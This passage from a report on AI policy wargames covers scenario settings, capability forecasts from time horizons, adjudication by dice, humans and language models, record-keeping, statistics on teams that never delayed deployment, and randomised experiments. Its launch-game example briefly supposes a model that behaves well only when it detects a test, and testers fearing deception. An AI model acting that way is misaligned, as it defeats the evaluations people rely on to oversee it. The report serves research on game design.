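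Pressure can conflict with likelihood too, because in the most likely week little happens and the players have no hard decision to make. Suppose the launch game's organisers have the rival announce a date, a newspaper print the memo and an investor threaten to leave, all in one week. If each event has a one-in-five chance in any week and they are independent, all three coincide about once in 125 weeks. The pressure may still be realistic, because a real chief executive's worries build up over months and a player has only ten minutes to absorb them, but nobody should treat that week as a forecast.

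The kind of realism that matters most depends on what the organisers want to claim. To learn why a lab might launch despite its doubts, they need realistic pressures, even if the dates are wrong. To estimate how often labs would do so, they also need a mix of scenarios that reflects how likely each one is. In both cases, players stop trying if they don't find the game believable, but the fact that they believe it is not evidence that the scenario is likely.

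### What the designer has to set

| Setting | In the launch game | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How long a task the new model can finish alone | Independent tests, checked against labs' figures for real work |
| Safety evidence | The model behaves well only when there are signs of a test | Labs' incident reports and pre-release tests |
| Lead over rivals | About two months | Release dates of comparable models, with an allowance for unreleased ones |
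| Compute (chips and data centres) | Enough to serve the new model or train the next, but not both | Company accounts and forecasts of chip supply |
| Law | Officials can order a delay | Laws in force, and a lawyer's view of pending bills |
| Who knows what | Only the safety team has seen the full results | Outside assessments and former staff |

Designers can easily get the last of these wrong, because outsiders see so little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good guide. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had unusually close access to the company. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Researchers at both organisations were also unsure how to read much of that evidence, because it had several plausible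 interpretations. In the launch game, the officials could therefore receive an assessor's conclusion with the reasons redacted, while the lab's players receive the evidence and have to argue about its meaning.

Settings also go out of date. In 2019, the designers of Intelligence Rising saw that research talent was concentrated at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and used talent to represent the concentration of power in AI. Compute later became a dominant constraint, and they added a separate rule for it at a participant's request. In about a third of the most recent games they studied, compute was the leading factor in China's actions towards Taiwan, which a game with the 2019 settings could have missed.

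### A year ahead at two speeds

The designer must specify what models will be able to do on the date of the game. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

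To project the 27-hour time horizon forward, the designer divides the number of months by the doubling time and doubles the 27 hours that many times. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a year contains 3.3 doublings, which multiply the time horizon by about ten, to roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. With a doubling time of seven months, a year contains 1.7 doublings, and the time horizon grows to about 89 hours, or a little over two working weeks.

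| Months ahead | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 272 hours | 89 hours | 3.1 |
| 18 | 864 hours | 160 hours | 5.4 |
| 24 | 2,743 hours | 291 hours | 9.4 |

In an update to its estimates, METR (2026) again found a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 as a whole. But it found 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. On its older set of tasks, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so the trend depends partly on which tasks the evaluators include. The November figure of 3.6 months, about 110 days, is in line with these recent rates. The slower, seven-month version thus assumes that progress falls back to its long-run average.

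Such a slowdown is possible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expected the growth of training compute and of labs' workforces to slow. But progress could also be faster than in the fast version. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time will keep shrinking, and a year could bring much more than 270 hours.

The starting point may matter even more than the pace. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October, agents working alone completed 46 per cent of real research tasks inside the company that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. The task length at which agents succeed half the time is therefore nearer three hours than 27 for this work. Starting from three hours, the fast pace gives about 30 hours after a year and the slow pace about ten. Starting from 27 hours instead of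 three changes the result ninefold, while switching between the slow and fast pace changes it threefold.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The gap itself is hard to dispute, but OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks also doubled between March and October, so the messiness of real work is no reason to assume that little will change in a year. The rates also differed greatly by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. A scenario should state which work its number describes, because a model that can finish a 270-hour programming job with a clear test of success may still fail at ordinary research that takes an afternoon.

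Players also need to know what a time horizon means for their decision, and experts haven't settled that. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon, if any, would make a lab prefer losing its human software engineers to losing its coding AI. Kokotajlo had earlier lowered the time horizon he required from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. The designer therefore has to tell players what the time horizon means in practice, for example that the new model can do a month of the rival's engineering work in a day.

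Changing the pace also changes how large a capability gap a given lead produces. A rival two months behind has a time horizon about 32 per cent shorter than the leader's at the fast pace, but only 18 per cent shorter at the slow one. The designer can keep the lead at two months in both versions and let the gap change, or keep the gap the same by lengthening the lead to nearly four months in the slow version. Either choice is reasonable, but players may respond to the lead when the designer thinks they are responding to the pace.

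A designer should run both the fast and slow versions because nobody can know beforehand which forecast is right. If the labs in the game launch at both speeds, people who disagree about AI progress can still use the result. If they launch only at the fast speed, the pace may be driving the decision, and a real lab's plan for delaying a release could fail when progress accelerates. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, applies the same standard to plans in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026). He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 allows or has no fallback in case the crucial events come later.

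### Four ways of handling an unknown future

The designers of Intelligence Rising made the technology tree in the first official version advance faster than their own median estimates, so that players would conclude that progress might be faster than they had expected. This also kept world politics familiar, since advanced AI arrived before much else had changed. The designers did not intend to persuade players that the pace was accurate, but Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the faster tree proved more accurate than the designers' expectations.

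That is a good reason not to set every game at the designers' own median. But it is a single case, and the facilitators make the remark without comparing the tree's dates with actual ones. They also admit that they did not specifically anticipate the release of ChatGPT and the interest that followed, although they had modelled a general boom in AI products. The game's two-year turns can also be too long for a pace that once seemed extreme. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow about a hundredfold in one turn, during which a lab would make many deployment decisions.

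Smith and colleagues set RAND's exercises only 12 to 18 months in the future because AI is improving so quickly. They tell players to assume that technology, politics and known vulnerabilities are much as they are today, except where the scenario specifies otherwise. Keeping these conditions fixed lets officials draw on what their agencies can do now instead of guessing what powers the agencies will have later.

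But the assumption becomes less consistent as AI progress speeds up. At the fast pace, time horizons multiply by 10 to 32 over 12 to 18 months. A world with AI agents that can seize factories would probably also have better AI for defending networks, and perhaps new laws. If players ask for defences that would exist by then, they have found a gap in the scenario rather than in the government's preparations. Designers could ask a few specialists what else would have changed by the game's date and add only the changes that affect the players' options.

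*AI 2027* takes the opposite approach and describes one future in detail, with dates and numbers. This makes it a convenient source for a game, because the designer can look up what the leading lab has in a given month and how far behind its rival is, and the details are mostly consistent. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, have also checked its predictions in public, which few designers do. In February 2026, they found that quantitative measures had advanced at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. For example, the scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, reaching 85 per cent by mid-2025, but the actual figure was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's revenue, however, slightly exceeded the prediction.

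Part of the apparent error came from a mistaken graph. Time horizons at 80 per cent reliability had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. A game that copied the published curve would have made AI progress too fast, even though the underlying model was nearly right.

The forecasts then moved back towards the original dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast the arrival in 2027 of AI that outperforms the best human AI researchers, assuming no deliberate slowdown. The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which Lifland and colleagues took to imply that AI progress was 1.7 times as fast as its historical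 rate. They judged this acceleration to be five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such an acceleration had been under 4 per cent even in their most aggressive model.

So the same scenario looked too fast in February and too slow in November, at least on the measures its authors used each time. It can still serve as a source, but a designer should note which version of the forecast a game uses and check it again before each series of runs. Results from games played in spring 2026 and that winter may differ because the players had read different news.

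The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, tried to cover many futures at once in *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). It listed 25 factors that could alter important policy decisions and kept nine that were fairly independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research and development at least threefold, or whether one developer is at least a year ahead. Nine such questions have 512 combinations of answers. CFG discarded the combinations that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten typical futures, and asked outside experts for criticism.

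The method shows designers which combinations they have left out, but its results depend heavily on the filters. A rule that forbids one pair of answers removes a quarter of the combinations, or 128 of the 512. CFG used such a rule to exclude an all-out race between the American and Chinese governments before AI can automate AI research, because it thought AI would not yet be a high enough national priority. RAND's Two Moonshots exercise opens with something close to the Chinese half of such a race, a huge state programme announced before anyone claims to have AGI. CFG also left out worlds in which powerful open-weight models exist and nobody misuses them on a large scale, because they matter less for policy, not because it thought them unlikely. The remaining futures are therefore useful for choosing a scenario, but they are not a representative sample of what may happen.

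### Checking the scenario

Expert review catches some mistakes in a scenario, but experts often share sources. CFG drew on an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and exchanged feedback with *AI 2027*'s team, which relies heavily on METR's measurements. Agreement among the three therefore doesn't amount to three independent opinions. A better review would include someone such as Naam, who thinks the forecasts are far too fast, and someone who has worked on releases at a lab and can identify approvals missing from the scenario.

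Reviewers also need specific questions. In *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, Turner and Kokotajlo (2025) suggest asking at each step what happens next and whether every actor is doing what best serves its interests. When they wrote a scenario in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, they realised that much of the technology for verifying the agreement did not yet exist, so they added a crash programme to build it. In the launch game, reviewers asking these questions would notice if a rival with a finished model, little cash and no safety worries waited for the lab to move.

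*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* also recommends "what if" questions, such as what would happen if making AI safe were much harder than expected. Each question can become another version of the game. With a limited number of groups, two or three versions that differ in something likely to change the decision are more useful than ten that differ only in background detail. A single scenario is better when the organisers want to see how much groups vary in the same situation.

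### Injects and briefings

A designer can script all the events in advance or let them follow from what the players do. Scripted events give every group the same news, so the organisers can compare the groups' responses. But if, for example, a newspaper prints a safety team's leaked memo in every run, the players running the lab can't prevent the leak by showing staff that they take the memo seriously. If the facilitator decides during play whether someone leaks the memo, the players' conduct matters, but two groups may get different news because they had different facilitators.

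An event with a written trigger avoids much of this. The organisers could decide beforehand that the memo leaks if the lab overrules its safety team without giving a reason, and otherwise stays private. Intelligence Rising has a version of this, because its designers attached harmful effects to particular AI applications in advance. Triggers take more preparation. Players will also always do something nobody foresaw, so the facilitator still needs some freedom, and the notetaker should record each time the facilitator uses it.

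Briefings can steer players before their first move. In Robot Insurgency, players try to identify an attacker, but the game is part of a series called "Day After AGI". A player who knows the series title has a reason to suspect AI regardless of the intelligence in the game. RAND's staff also prepare courses of action, which make some responses easier to think of than others. Both problems would be serious in a study of what officials would conclude on their own.

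The wording of a briefing can influence players' decisions even when the facts stay the same. "The safety team cannot explain the result" and "the safety team fears that the model is deceiving it" could describe the same test, but the second strongly suggests that the lab should wait. Organisers can reduce this influence by separating test results from opinions about them, and by giving the opinions to players whose characters would hold them. Before the first move, they could also ask each player privately what the organisers seem to want. If most players give the same answer, the organisers should rewrite the briefing.

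### Does a vivid scenario make its future seem likelier?

Critics of scenarios object that a detailed story makes one future feel probable because people can picture it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), with participants at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47 per cent, while the first group's was 0.14 per cent.

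The added detail supplied a cause, which made the outcome easier to imagine but the whole story less likely. Likewise, if an AI scenario has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 per cent. If Perla and McGrady are right about how games persuade, a game could well have a stronger effect than a written sentence, though the conference experiment didn't test this.

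Based on facilitators' impressions, Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players' beliefs changed greatly during Intelligence Rising, and that playing made radical change from AI seem a normal thing to discuss. The players' beliefs probably became more accurate, since AI progress did turn out to be fast, but the game would presumably have changed them just as much if progress had stalled.

Showing players several scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, describes experiments in which experts worked through many detailed possible futures. They tended to raise their probability estimates for each, until the total exceeded 100 per cent. Playing four AI scenarios could likewise lead people to overestimate the probability of all four.

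The objection matters less for the choices players make during a game, because they can decide whether to launch in a world where the rival is two months behind without thinking that world likely. It matters more when the scenario leaves a fact open, such as whether the model is deceiving its testers, because a frightening briefing can raise players' estimate of the danger and so change their choices. It applies fully to what officials and executives believe after the game. To measure the effect on beliefs, organisers can ask players before and after the game to divide 100 per cent among several futures, including "none of these", and compare the changes with those of people who only read the briefing.

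## Deciding outcomes and counting results

Two groups can play the same scenario, make the same moves and still reach different endings, because someone or something must decide what the moves cause. Wargamers have disagreed for two centuries about how much freedom to give umpires. In the 1820s, players of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel used tables and dice to settle clashes between cannon and infantry. By the 1870s, many umpires relied on their own judgement because the rules took too long to apply.

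Rubel's distinction between rigid games, decided by rules, and free games, decided by umpires, reflects that disagreement. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) describes a third kind, semi-rigid adjudication, from the US Naval War College's handbook. It starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator overrule them. AI games tend to be free or semi-rigid because nobody has a table of outcomes for events such as a lab launching a model that its own safety team distrusts.

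### Choosing the number of dice

Dice seem to take the decision away from the facilitator. They also represent the many things that neither designers nor players can foresee, which CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* gives as the main reason for including chance. According to the slides *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the facilitator in Intelligence Rising resolves actions with several six-sided dice, and a 5 or 6 is a success. The slides don't specify how many dice to roll for a move or how many must succeed.

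Each die fails with probability 2/3, so *n* dice all fail with probability (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup>. If one success is enough, the move succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Dice | Chance of at least one success | Chance of at least two | Chance that three moves in a row each get at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 11% | 17% |
| 3 | 70% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 52% |
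| 6 | 91% | 65% | 76% |

Suppose the officials in the launch game order the lab to delay. A facilitator who expects the courts to block the order might roll two dice, and one who expects it to be popular might roll four. The order takes effect 56 per cent of the time with two dice and 80 per cent with four. A policy that needs three such moves succeeds 17 per cent of the time with two dice per move and 52 per cent with four. So even though the dice are fair, the facilitator decides much of the outcome by choosing how many to roll. Designers can reduce this freedom by tying the number of dice to a team's score, although someone still has to decide whether a particular move depends on, for example, soft power or cyber power.

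This matters when people count results across games. Over 43 games, an order that gets two dice would succeed about 24 times, and one that gets four would succeed about 34 times. Either figure, if reported as the success rate of government orders, would only reflect the facilitator's opinion of their chances. More games would make the figure more precise but wouldn't correct an error in that opinion. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) make the same point about repeated runs of one language model.

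### The adjudicator as a player

A facilitator can't look up the right number of dice to roll when the problem is new. *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2011) explains that an umpire can roll against known statistics in small battles because physics and long experience supply the odds. A new kind of problem, such as an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, has no past cases to count. The adjudicators first have to decide what could happen, then which of those things did happen, and then what to tell each team, while knowing no more than the players about how such a world works.

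Downes-Martin concludes that adjudicators, whom he calls the "diabolus in machina" (devil in the machine), are the dominant players in such games because their beliefs drive the result. He thinks expert advice doesn't solve this, because experience in familiar situations tends to make people overconfident in new ones. He also asks why the adjudicators' advisers aren't playing if they know better than the players. The later journal version, *Adjudication* (Downes-Martin, 2013), limits the criticism to games that explore novel problems, excluding those that teach officers about well-understood ones. Nearly all AI deployment games explore novel problems. Their facilitators decide whether a possibly unsafe model harms anyone, which is what the lab's players are trying to judge.

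He proposes two remedies. Analysts could study the adjudicators' moves and beliefs as well as the players'. They could also pay less attention to the players' decisions and more to why players made them, what they meant to signal and how others understood it. Analysts of a 2009 nuclear wargame at the Naval War College took the second approach, comparing the messages each side meant to send with those its adversary received. In the launch game, the lab might delay to show that it is being careful, while the rival concludes that the lab's model has failed and that there is no need to hurry. That misunderstanding is useful to know about even if the facilitator invented every sales figure.

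The case for studying beliefs is weaker than the case for studying adjudicators. Downes-Martin argues that people can't foresee how they would decide with different information, but that their beliefs survive even contrary evidence and should therefore carry over from the game to real life. He presents this as a hypothesis and accepts that what people say they believe is unreliable, so analysts have to infer beliefs from what players do. The experiments in which role-playing groups came fairly close to real decisions also suggest that game decisions have some predictive value. Studying the adjudicator doesn't depend on these psychological claims, and it can start with the facilitator writing down the odds, and the reason for them, before each roll.

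### Letting the players argue

In a matrix game, players argue openly about whether an action would succeed. The player who proposes it gives reasons why it should, the others give reasons why it shouldn't, and someone converts the arguments into odds for a dice roll. Epstein describes a version that the wargame designer Tom Mouat recommends for analytical games. All the participants estimate the odds separately and reveal their estimates at the same time, so nobody can wait to hear what the most senior person thinks.

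In groups of fewer than about 20, Mouat uses the median, so that one extreme estimate has little effect on the result. If five people put the chance that the rival's launch succeeds at 20, 30, 30, 40 and 90 per cent, the median is 30 per cent, while the average is 42. The organisers also record the spread, because strong disagreement about the odds is also a finding.

The method suits deployment games because the participants often know more than the facilitator about some part of the problem. But the players also have a stake in the answer. The player who leads the lab's sales team would like the rival's launch to fail and may underestimate its chances. A vote also does not correct a belief that everyone in the room shares, such as the agreement among the players in Washington that a hidden superintelligence would outmanoeuvre them.

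### Computer models

The Naval War College tried a more mechanical approach in Global 21, the largest game in its history, with more than 700 participants and nine 20-hour days of play. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, report that a set of simulation tools called Virtual Wizard helped determine whether each side had found certain ships and could track them. They judge that the tools made detection more realistic in a part of the game where players' decisions depended on it.

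The improvement made the game harder to run. In the college's usual games, adjudicators work out results during a pause between turns, often overnight. The simulation needed human decisions while it was running, as well as details such as course and speed that a game about high-level command normally leaves out. Some players therefore had to serve as watch officers and make tactical choices during adjudication, and analysts then had to separate those choices from the commanders'. The college also needed more computers and space, and staff who could tell whether an output made military sense. Compton and colleagues warn that designers may start to build a game around what the model can process instead of the question they want to answer.

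They conclude that a computer model is worth its price when the research question depends on outcomes that human adjudicators can't credibly produce. A deployment game probably has few such outcomes. A spreadsheet could calculate whether the lab has enough chips to serve its new AI model while it trains the next, or when its cash will run out. But for how many customers would leave, or whether an official would order a delay, it could only return whatever the designer had typed in, and players might trust that answer more because it came from a computer.

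### Language models as adjudicators

A language model can rule on moves that a spreadsheet could not process. ExpertTheory's platform Providence used one to run The Great Panic, a game about a zombie outbreak. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame?* recounts the game from the perspective of the player who led the United States. Each turn, the player submitted two moves in ordinary prose. The AI resolved every team's moves, and the players received new briefings and a feed of invented news stories, with seven headlines in the first turn and 14 in the second.

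One American move proposed a joint task force with the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, which nobody was playing. The next news feed announced that the association had agreed. A deployment game could use the same technique to include courts, customers and foreign regulators without recruiting anyone to play them. But the AI would decide what all of them wanted, so Downes-Martin's criticism would fully apply. The AI might also favour a move because the player had described it well. Organisers could check for this by asking it to rule on a plain and a polished version of the same move.

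War Room (2026) reports that faculty at the US Army War College discuss the moves themselves and use a language model to add detail to the results. This saves much of the work and leaves people responsible for the outcome.

Epstein measured how much AI rulings vary, using 378 moves from nine games in which every player followed a script about the aftermath of the attack on Hugging Face. Epstein kept each roll of a 20-sided die and changed only who set the number it had to reach. In one case the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the move succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ruling freely on the same move, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the move failed.

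How much freedom a model had in deciding outcomes mattered more than which model was used. Running the same model a second time changed 3 to 6 per cent of outcomes when it could only adjust the rulebook's result, and 14 to 16 per cent when it ruled freely. Switching to another company's model changed only about three percentage points more than a rerun did, and nine games are too few to be sure of that difference.

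A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279, because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures. Results that rested on more rulings were less affected by the change of adjudicator. In all nine games, the actors adopted a condition on releasing future AI agents. That result rested on 190 rulings and held under every change of adjudicator, although it did not occur in one game of one rerun. Another result, that the next generation of agents took up its predecessors' work, rested on only 15 rulings. It occurred in six games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel.

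The experiment shows how often adjudicators disagree, but not which of them is right. The rulebook also favoured players. They claimed an average success rate of about 59 per cent, and it gave them 74, partly because it added a bonus when a move had more arguments for it than against it. A player who thought of two more arguments could gain ten percentage points. It would be worth repeating the experiment with human facilitators, who could rule again on moves from an old game without seeing the original outcomes.

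### What to record and who should code it

Such a test requires a record of the moves, the odds and the rolls. For each decision, a notetaker should record the time, what the players knew, which options they considered and why they chose as they did. For each ruling, the notetaker should record who made it, the odds, the reason, and whether it followed a written rule or was improvised.

The records of Global 21 were inconsistent. Several adjudicators described the same engagement using different names for the same ships, and the account of a single decision could be split between a slide, a spreadsheet and someone's notes. The AI tools the college tried were good at describing events but unreliable at judging which of them mattered. Compton and colleagues recommend one name for each unit, a time-stamped entry that links every decision to its stated reason and outcome, and a note of who recorded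 what. An AI game needs equally careful records, because players may have used "the new model" for three different systems by the fourth turn.

Someone then has to code the notes, which means sorting what happened into categories that can be counted. This takes judgement. Coders must decide, for example, whether it counts as a delay when a team spends another turn on safety research before finishing its system, and whether safety was the reason when a team waits because it fears both an accident and a cyberattack. They need written definitions before they open the notes, and at least two people should code each run separately.

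The game's designers should not assign the categories, because they know what the game was built to show and may have a stake in showing it. Designers who attended will also fill gaps in the notes from memory, and those who also facilitated, as in Intelligence Rising, would be interpreting the results of their own rulings. But designers understand the game better than an outsider does, so it makes sense for them to help write the definitions and answer factual questions.

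Coders' overall agreement can be misleading when the event is rare. Suppose two coders read the notes from 40 runs, and each finds a delay in four runs, but never in the same run. They agree on 32 of the 40 runs, or 80 per cent, without agreeing on a single delay. Researchers should therefore also report how often the coders agreed that a delay occurred.

Missing records are harder to repair. The form for Intelligence Rising asked facilitators to recount the early, middle, late and final stages of a game, list any changes to the format, and rank the presence of 11 themes. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had completed forms for only 17 of the 43 games, though facilitators had also written reports to clients for about a quarter of the games. Suppose 12 of the 17 forms mentioned a broken treaty. That is 71 per cent of the recorded games, but the share across all 43 could be from 28 per cent (if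 none of the other 26 had one) to 88 per cent (if they all did). The recorded games may also be unusual, since facilitators are probably more likely to fill in a form after a memorable session.

### No delays in 43 games

No team in the 43 games delayed a top-level system over imminent safety concerns, which is the closest these games come to a statistic about deployment. Suppose that each game has the same probability *r* of such a delay, and that the games are independent. The chance of seeing no delays is then (1 − *r*)<sup>43</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 6.7 per cent, so this is the 95 per cent upper bound on *r*.

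The 43 games weren't independent, because one of the same three people facilitated each game. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average number of games per facilitator, about 14.3, and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two games with the same facilitator. If *ρ* is 0.2, the divisor is 3.67, so the 43 games provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

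| Correlation between runs under one facilitator | Effective number of runs | 95% upper bound on the rate of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 6.7% |
| 0.05 | 25.8 | 11.0% |
| 0.2 | 11.7 | 22.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.6 | 41% |
| 1 | 3 | 63% |

The correlation of 0.2 is an assumption, and nobody can estimate the true value from these games because they all had the same outcome. The correction is also approximate and assumes that the three facilitators ran equal numbers of games. In the study's list, the first-named facilitator is one person in 20 games, a second in 13 and a third in 10. With that split and the same correlation, the effective number is 11 and the bound about 24 per cent. Some games had more than one facilitator, and all three exchanged lessons for years, which probably reduces the effective number further.

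The count is also uncertain. Facilitators offered the choice in "almost all games", so there were fewer than 43 opportunities. With 35 opportunities, the bound for independent games would be 8.2 per cent. With 43 opportunities and one delay that the facilitators had forgotten in a game without forms, it would be about 10.6 per cent. They are perhaps unlikely to have forgotten one, since a team's refusal to launch the winning system would have been memorable.

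These figures apply only to further games with the same rules, facilitators and kind of player, and the rules gave teams almost no reward for delaying. The figures therefore put no limit on how often real labs delay. A thousand more such games without a delay would lower the upper bound on the delay rate in the game to about 0.3 per cent, if the games were independent, but real labs could still be delaying half their launches.

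## Randomised experiments with human players

An experiment can test what makes teams delay deployment by randomly assigning groups to two versions of a game and comparing their decisions. The versions differ in one respect, such as whether the players know how far ahead a rival is. Repeating a game under the same rules cannot show what causes a delay, because it provides no such comparison.

Random assignment matters because groups differ in ways that nobody can list in full. If the organisers gave one version of the game to a class of safety researchers and the other to a class of business students, any difference in the results might come from the players rather than the version. If they assign versions by coin toss, cautious groups are equally likely to get either version, and over many groups they spread out fairly evenly.

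Critics writing in War on the Rocks in 2026 complain that most of the games they have reviewed that are called analytic lack enough runs, control versions or statistics. They add that players' backgrounds and moods vary too much for any affordable series of human games to account for all the variation. With random assignment, organisers don't have to account for each difference between players, because those differences become chance variation, which makes an effect harder to detect but doesn't favour either version. The critics also note that games push players towards action. That pressure is present in both versions, so it distorts the gap between them less than it distorts the share of groups that launch.

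### Two experiments on nuclear weapons

The best-known experimental wargames are about nuclear weapons, and only their method applies to AI. Reddie, Goldblum and others set out the idea of experimental wargames in *Next-generation wargames*, a 2018 article in *Science*. Their game, SIGNAL, is the one in which players assumed an unlabelled country was Russia. Three people play online for five rounds as Green, Purple and Orange, competing for territory, infrastructure and resources.

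In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, Reddie and Goldblum (2023) used it to ask whether smaller, more specialised nuclear weapons make nuclear war more likely. In 209 games, Green and Purple had only high-yield weapons. In another 216, they also had low-yield weapons and weapons that disable infrastructure with an electromagnetic pulse.

At least one player used a nuclear weapon in about 73 per cent of games in each version. The extra weapons raised the odds of nuclear use (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't) by an estimated 2 per cent. Allowing for chance, the results of the 425 games are consistent with anything from a fall of a third in those odds to a rise of more than half, so they do not rule out a moderate effect.

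The last-turn effect that worried Rubel appears in these results. When Reddie and Goldblum left out the final round, the share of games with nuclear use in the high-yield version dropped from 73 to 61 per cent, so in roughly one in eight of those games the first nuclear use came in the last round.

Reddie and Goldblum also put the question to 208 people in a survey that asked each of them to advise a fictional leader through three crises. About a third of respondents recommended nuclear use when they had only high-yield weapons, and more than 60 per cent did when they had the other types too. The effect was large in the survey and tiny in the game, and chance can't plausibly explain the difference. One possible reason is that people answering a survey have "no skin in the game", as Reddie says in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game* (2019). Respondents could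 also recommend as many options as they liked, and the effect weakened when Reddie and Goldblum counted only each person's first choice. Advising a leader is also a different task from competing against two other players, so the game's greater realism may not explain the whole gap.

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), 580 players formed 115 teams of four to six, and each team acted as the cabinet of one of two equally strong nuclear states. The teams had about three hours for two crises, the second much more dangerous than the first. Some teams learned that they had an exploit, a way to hack the other state's nuclear command system and stop it from launching. Some learned that they had a vulnerability, meaning that the other state could do this to them. Random assignment determined whether each team had an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither.

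| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, only teams with an exploit used nuclear weapons, and a vulnerability alone tended to make teams more careful. Many strategists had instead feared that a state with a vulnerable command system would strike first while it still could. If the four versions had similar numbers of teams, the percentages in the last column come from only about nine teams. Still, if exploits made no difference, the chance that all nine would have one is below one in 500, so the link between exploits and nuclear use is fairly firm. The difference in alerts is much weaker evidence, because chance could easily produce it with fewer than 30 teams per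 version.

Erik Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, has used smaller experimental games, played in person, to study drones and crisis escalation.

### Experiments about AI

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments on AI with American national security experts. The experts were less likely to take military action when AI had analysed the intelligence than when people had. They were also more willing to retaliate for an accident that killed American troops if it involved a rival's AI-enabled weapon than if it involved only human operators.

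Christopher Whyte compared three versions of a crisis in two large simulations with military and policy professionals. According to Virginia Commonwealth University, where Whyte works, one version had no AI, one had AI as a decision aid, and one had AI that could make decisions by itself. Participants hesitated and asked for more intelligence when the AI was in charge, but behaved much as usual when it was only an aid.

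In both cases, officials are using AI in a conflict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) comes closer to a lab's decision. Its 338 participants, recruited online, played in pairs as rival companies. In each round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and had a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20 per cent chance of ending it. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of the game's currency, and tied players split the prize. But a winner or tied player could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was a fixed maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe.

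The researchers originally planned to compare versions with this maximum set at 60 per cent and 90 per cent, and players chose Unsafe about equally often in both. The researchers later added a version with a maximum of 10 per cent.

The rules may explain why the higher risk made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always choose Safe tie and earn 59 units each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the race and earns about 99 units on average when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, or 103 when it is 60 per cent. If both players always choose Unsafe, the higher maximum cuts each player's expected earnings from 27 units to 7. But if only one of them then switched to Safe, that player would lose the race and earn only 5.4 units. A selfish player therefore has reason to take risks in both versions, much as teams in Intelligence Rising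 had reason to deploy.

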